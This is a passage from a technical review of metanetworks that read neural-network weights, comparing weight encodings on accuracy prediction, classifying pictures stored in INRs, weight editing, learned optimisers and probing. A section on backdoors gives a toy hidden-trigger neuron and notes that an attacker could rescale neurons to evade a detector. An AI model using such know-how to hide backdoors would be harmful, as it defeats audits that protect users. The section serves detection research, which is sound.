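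The flat vector beat the unordered set in all six tests, by much more than the variation between runs. This confirms the ranking from the sine-wave test, which had been in doubt. The set performed much worse when architectures were mixed, probably because a weight of a given size means different things in a transformer and in a plain convolutional network, and the set does not show where the weight came from.

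With 15,000 mixed networks for training, the graph encoding outperformed the flat vector by only 0.025. The gap grew to 0.070 with 1,500 networks and to 0.214 when the test networks were wider than any in training. A flat-vector model can apparently learn much of what the graph provides if it has enough examples that resemble the test networks. The graph's built-in symmetry helps much more when the model has too few such examples.

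The choice of score also affects the comparison. For the wider CNNs, the flat vector had a tau of 0.760 but an R² of only 0.387, while the set had a tau of 0.683 and an R² of 0.741. Tau depends only on the order of the predictions, whereas R² also falls when all predictions are too high or too low. The flat vector therefore ranked the wider networks better than the set did, but its predictions were further from their actual accuracy. The graph was best on both measures, with an R² of 0.891.

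### Architectures absent from training

A harder test is to apply a metanetwork to an architecture it wasn't trained on. Andreis and colleagues trained metanetworks on zoos of networks with three convolutional and two fully connected layers, then tested them on the zoos by Unterthiner and colleagues, whose networks have one fewer fully connected layer. Training and test zoos each covered three image datasets, which gives nine pairs. The average tau was 0.51 for an unordered set, 0.49 for the neural graph of Kofinas and colleagues and 0.57 for SNE. SNE beat the unordered set in eight of the nine pairs.

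All three scores are low compared with the 0.9 or more that metanetworks reach on a familiar architecture. A tau of 0.57 means that SNE ordered about 79% of pairs correctly, compared with about 75% for the other two.

The result that an unordered set beat a graph deserves caution. The graph beat the set in four of the nine pairs, and its score varied by up to 0.13 between runs, while the set's varied by at most 0.001. More than half of the total difference comes from one pair, training on CIFAR-10 networks and testing on MNIST networks, where the graph scored 0.352 and the set 0.459.

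The result from Andreis and colleagues also conflicts with that of Lim and colleagues, whose graph metanetwork far outperformed an unordered set encoding on networks wider than those in training. Differences in training data probably explain much of the conflict. Lim and colleagues trained on many architectures, so their metanetwork had to learn rules that work across them. Each graph model in the test by Andreis and colleagues trained on only one architecture and could rely on its particular depth and layer sizes. A graph encoding lets a metanetwork process a new architecture, but the training data must require it to learn what architectures have in common.

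StatNN came close to SNE on new datasets, but Andreis and colleagues excluded it from this test because it requires all networks to have the same architecture. However, Kofinas and colleagues ran StatNN on networks of varying depth, so the test could have included some version of it.

Andreis and colleagues also tested SNE on small vision transformers trained on MNIST, after training it only on convolutional networks. The transformers have about five times as many parameters as those networks. SNE reached a tau of 0.46, 0.33 or 0.37, depending on the dataset of its training zoo, while an unordered set scored between 0.19 and 0.20. The neural graph, when trained on convolutional networks, could not process the transformers. SNE evidently learned some signs of accuracy common to both kinds of network, but a tau of 0.33 means it ordered only 66% of pairs correctly, where guessing gives 50%.

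In one case, on Schürholt and colleagues' zoo of larger SVHN networks, SNE had a tau of 0.67 without any training on that zoo. An earlier model, which compresses flat vectors into short codes, had 0.45 even though it was trained on that zoo.

More recent work extends this kind of test to neural radiance fields (NeRFs), which are INRs that store a three-dimensional scene so that it can be rendered from any viewpoint. Ballerini (2026), in *Weight Space Representation Learning on Diverse NeRF Architectures*, trained a graph metanetwork on NeRFs from three families: fully connected networks and two designs that keep part of the scene in grids or tables of learned numbers. Experiments on 13 architectures covered classification, retrieval and language tasks, and included architectures that were absent from training. The metanetwork matched or exceeded methods built for a single architecture. Ballerini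 reports that a contrastive objective, which pulls the vectors of matching examples together (presumably NeRFs of the same object) and pushes others apart, helped make the vectors independent of architecture.

### Forecasts for larger networks

Städeli and colleagues compared how well layer statistics and a learned encoder, SANE, predict the accuracy of partly trained networks. They used nine model zoos, including some made up of ResNet-18s and vision transformers. SANE cuts a network's weights into pieces and compresses each piece into a short vector.

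The statistics gave better forecasts than SANE five epochs ahead, and SANE gave better forecasts of final accuracy, but each advantage held in only six of the nine zoos. Compared with a method that uses only the accuracy so far, SANE reduced the error in forecasts of final accuracy by a median of 37.9%, and the statistics reduced it by a median of 32.1%.

The ranking of methods changed when the researchers used the forecasts to stop weak training runs early. They measured how much accuracy was lost when the best network was among those stopped. In the ResNet-18 and transformer zoos, ranking runs by their current accuracy lost 6.4 percentage points on average. Forecasts from past accuracy and loss reduced this to 0.51 points, and adding layer statistics reduced it to 0.17. The three SANE-based methods lost between 1.9 and 9.9 points. An encoder with a lower average error can therefore still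 lead to worse decisions, because choosing which runs to stop depends mostly on ranking the few best networks correctly.

Layer statistics may owe some of this success to revealing the networks' settings, as Städeli and colleagues suspect. The networks in the ResNet-18 zoos differ mainly in width, and wider networks usually have smaller individual weights at the start of training. Städeli and colleagues recommend a baseline that receives the settings directly. They trained on few networks, with only 147 in the transformer zoo, and ran each experiment with one random seed. They did not test a graph encoding, so the study does not show whether one would beat the statistics on networks of this size.

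### Classifying the pictures stored in INRs

Accuracy prediction can succeed with rough summaries of the weights, but to classify an INR, the metanetwork must work out what the stored picture shows. The equivariant designs differ much more on this task. In 2024, Kofinas and colleagues reported accuracies up to 11.6 points above the best earlier equivariant metanetwork on MNIST and up to 7.8 points above it on Fashion-MNIST. DWSNet and NFN could fit the training INRs just as well, but were less accurate on new ones.

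Overfitting is a general problem for metanetworks. Kofinas and colleagues suspect that it explains much of the remaining gap between metanetworks and ordinary image classifiers that see the original pictures. They cite Navon and colleagues, who gained 8 points of accuracy by adding nine more INRs for each training picture. Separately trained INRs of the same picture differ in more than neuron order, so the added INRs give a metanetwork information that built-in permutation symmetry does not.

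*Dynamic Neural Graph Encoding of Inference Processes in Deep Weight Space* repeated the comparison in 2026 with ten INRs for each picture. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the graph models in it also used 64 probe inputs:

| Metanetwork | Its parameters | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFN | 135 million | 92.9 | 75.6 | 46.6 | 20.6 |
| NFT-based encoder | 59 million | 98.5 | 79.3 | 63.4 | 31.3 |
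| Static graph network | 6 million | 97.3 | 86.5 | 55.1 | 26.5 |
| Static graph transformer | 6 million | 96.8 | 85.2 | 57.7 | 31.7 |
| Full dynamic-graph system | 6 million | 98.6 | 90.6 | 73.2 | 42.4 |

The full system leads by about 10 points on the two CIFAR datasets, mostly because of how it uses the original pictures. The dynamic graph turns the INR's weights into a vector, a second part spreads this vector over a small grid, and a decoder learns to redraw the original picture from the grid. After this training, an ordinary image classifier takes the grid as input. The NFT-based encoder also learns from the pictures, but it rebuilds the INR's weights and compares the picture they produce with the original. Trained this way, the dynamic graph reached only 56.3% on CIFAR-10.

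The paper's ablation tests show that the graph encoding alone contributes little to the lead. With a simple classifier on top, the dynamic graph reached 54.0% on CIFAR-10, slightly below both static graph models. Learning to redraw the image without the grid gave 54.5%. With the grid, accuracy was 66.4%, and adding rotated and mirrored copies of the images raised it to 73.2%. The system does well because it turns the weights back into something like an image, which image classifiers handle well.

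Yang, Salzmann and Süsstrunk, in *Weight Space Representation Learning via Neural Field Adaptation*, make the INRs themselves easier to compare. They store each picture or shape as a small low-rank adapter that modifies a shared pretrained network. They report that the adapter weights represent the data well, differ clearly between examples and reflect the examples' meaning. Because every INR must start from the same network, the method suits researchers who create their own INRs but not those who receive networks from unrelated sources.

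### Editing and training networks

Flat vectors do worst when the metanetwork has to return new weights. Lim and colleagues compared models that edit an MNIST INR to thicken the strokes of its digit. The mean squared error was 0.306 for the flat vector and 0.307 for the flat vector with reordered copies, so the extra copies did not help. It was about 0.07 for both versions of NFN, 0.060 for the graph metanetwork and 0.051 for NFT. The gap was smaller when the task was to increase the contrast of pictures, where the error was 0.031 for the flat vector and 0.020 for the equivariant models.

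Kofinas and colleagues used their graph models as learned optimisers, which compute the weight updates during training in place of a fixed rule such as Adam. They trained the optimisers on a small Fashion-MNIST network and then applied them to a CIFAR-10 network with up to twice as many channels per layer. After 1,000 training steps, the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was 54.8% with Adam and 57.6% with a learned optimiser that treats each weight separately. Adding NFN to that optimiser gave 58.0%, while adding averages over each layer instead gave 59.1%, even though the averages contain no information about which neurons are connected. The graph transformer reached 60.8% and the graph network 64.4%. The graph network's higher accuracy shows that information about connections can help on a larger network and a new task.

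### Running the network instead of reading its weights

Another approach avoids neuron order altogether by feeding inputs to the network and reading its outputs. Kahana and colleagues do this in *Deep Linear Probe Generators*, which Han and colleagues list among the probing methods that need no explicit alignment. Write $f_v$ for the function that a network with parameters $v$ computes. A probing model chooses inputs $x_1, \dots, x_k$ and predicts

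$$\Psi(v) = \rho\big(f_v(x_1), \dots, f_v(x_k)\big),$$

where $\rho$ is an ordinary classifier. Training can adjust both the inputs and $\rho$.

Reordering neurons, rescaling, sign flips and any other changes that preserve the function $f_v$ do not change a prediction based on the network's outputs, whereas an encoding of the weights has to handle each of these symmetries separately. A single output can be enough to tell two functions apart. For example, at $x = 2$ the networks (1, −1, 3, 5) and (1, −1, 5, 3) output 6 and 10.

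Classifying networks from their outputs is a strong alternative for INRs, where each output is a point of the stored picture. In the audits by Cha and colleagues, a linear model that used network outputs was more accurate than every set model on MNIST digits. The probe features of Kofinas and colleagues, which combine outputs with weights, improved INR classification for both the graph network and the transformer. Metanetworks that use only weights should therefore be compared with a much simpler model that uses outputs, but most of the comparisons above do not include one.

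Learned probe inputs are useful for predicting a network's accuracy only when the analyst has no labelled test images to measure it. Even then, the analyst has to run the network, which requires its complete code and input format as well as its parameters.

Some questions about a network also can't be answered from its outputs, however many inputs one tries. The networks (1, −1, 3, 5) and (2, −1, 1.5, 5) give the same output for every input, so no probing model can determine which has the larger sum of squared weights. Outputs alone also can't determine which neuron to prune or how to edit a particular weight.

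### Backdoors

A backdoored network behaves normally until its input contains a trigger chosen by an attacker, such as a small sticker in a photograph. Detecting one is a natural use for metanetworks, because the weights must contain the backdoor even if the outputs for ordinary inputs never show it. For example, add a third hidden neuron to the small network:

$$g(x) = 3\,\mathrm{relu}(x) + 5\,\mathrm{relu}(-x) - 300\,\mathrm{relu}(x - 100).$$

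The modified network gives the same output as the original for every $x$ up to 100, but at $x = 101$ it gives 3 instead of 303. Testing inputs between −100 and 100 does not expose the difference, but the neuron's bias of −100 and outgoing weight of −300 stand out in the list of parameters.

Real backdoors can be harder to see, because training can spread them over many neurons with ordinary weights. To detect them, an analyst would train clean and backdoored networks and teach a metanetwork to tell them apart. As in property inference, the metanetwork might instead learn some other difference between the two groups. An attacker could also rescale the neurons before publishing the network, so a detector would need either normalised weights or a design that handles rescaling.

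High scores on accuracy prediction are weak evidence that a metanetwork could find backdoors. Layer statistics are nearly enough to rank ordinary networks by accuracy, but a backdoor may depend on a few particular connections and hardly change those statistics. The zoos in the tests above were not built to contain backdoored networks, so the results don't show which encoding would be best for finding backdoors.

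### Scores from different papers

The 2026 position paper *Weight Space Learning Needs to Unify Benchmarking!* by Ettling and colleagues sorts tasks by whether they predict a property of a network or produce new weights, and by whether they start from a single saved state or several states from one training run. Städeli and colleagues use this taxonomy. A good score on one kind of task is weak evidence of how well a method will do on the others. For example, NFT did worse than DWSNet at reading the frequency of a sine wave but better than the graph metanetwork at thickening digits.

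Published scores for the same method on the same task can differ by more than the gaps between methods that they are meant to measure. The two figures for NFN on the SVHN zoo are one example. Another is the static graph network, which scores 91.4% on one collection of MNIST INRs and 79.6% on another.

The papers also differ in which methods they compare. Andreis and colleagues left out the graph metanetworks of Lim and colleagues because no code or data was public. Lim and colleagues left DWSNet and NFN out of their test on mixed architectures because these models cannot process normalisation layers or networks of different sizes, and Kofinas and colleagues did not test a set encoder for predicting accuracy. As a result, the only direct comparison here between SNE and a graph encoding comes from SNE's designers. None of these papers tests the group of sets by Ganju and colleagues, the encoding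 that did best in the 2018 thesis.

Researchers also tend to tune their own model more carefully than its competitors, often without meaning to. In nearly all the comparisons above, the new model has the best score or is within a few thousandths of it. Differences in model size make these results harder to judge. The largest model in the 2026 INR comparison has more than 20 times as many parameters as the smallest, and the sine-wave models range from 14,000 to 6 million parameters.

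Finally, most of the input networks are tiny. Those of Lim and colleagues have at most 87,658 parameters, and the sine-wave INRs have 1,153. A metanetwork can store a vector for every weight at that size, but doing so takes a lot of memory and computation for networks with millions of parameters. Layer statistics take almost no computation at any size, so a graph encoding that performs slightly better on tiny networks might not be worth the extra computation on large ones.
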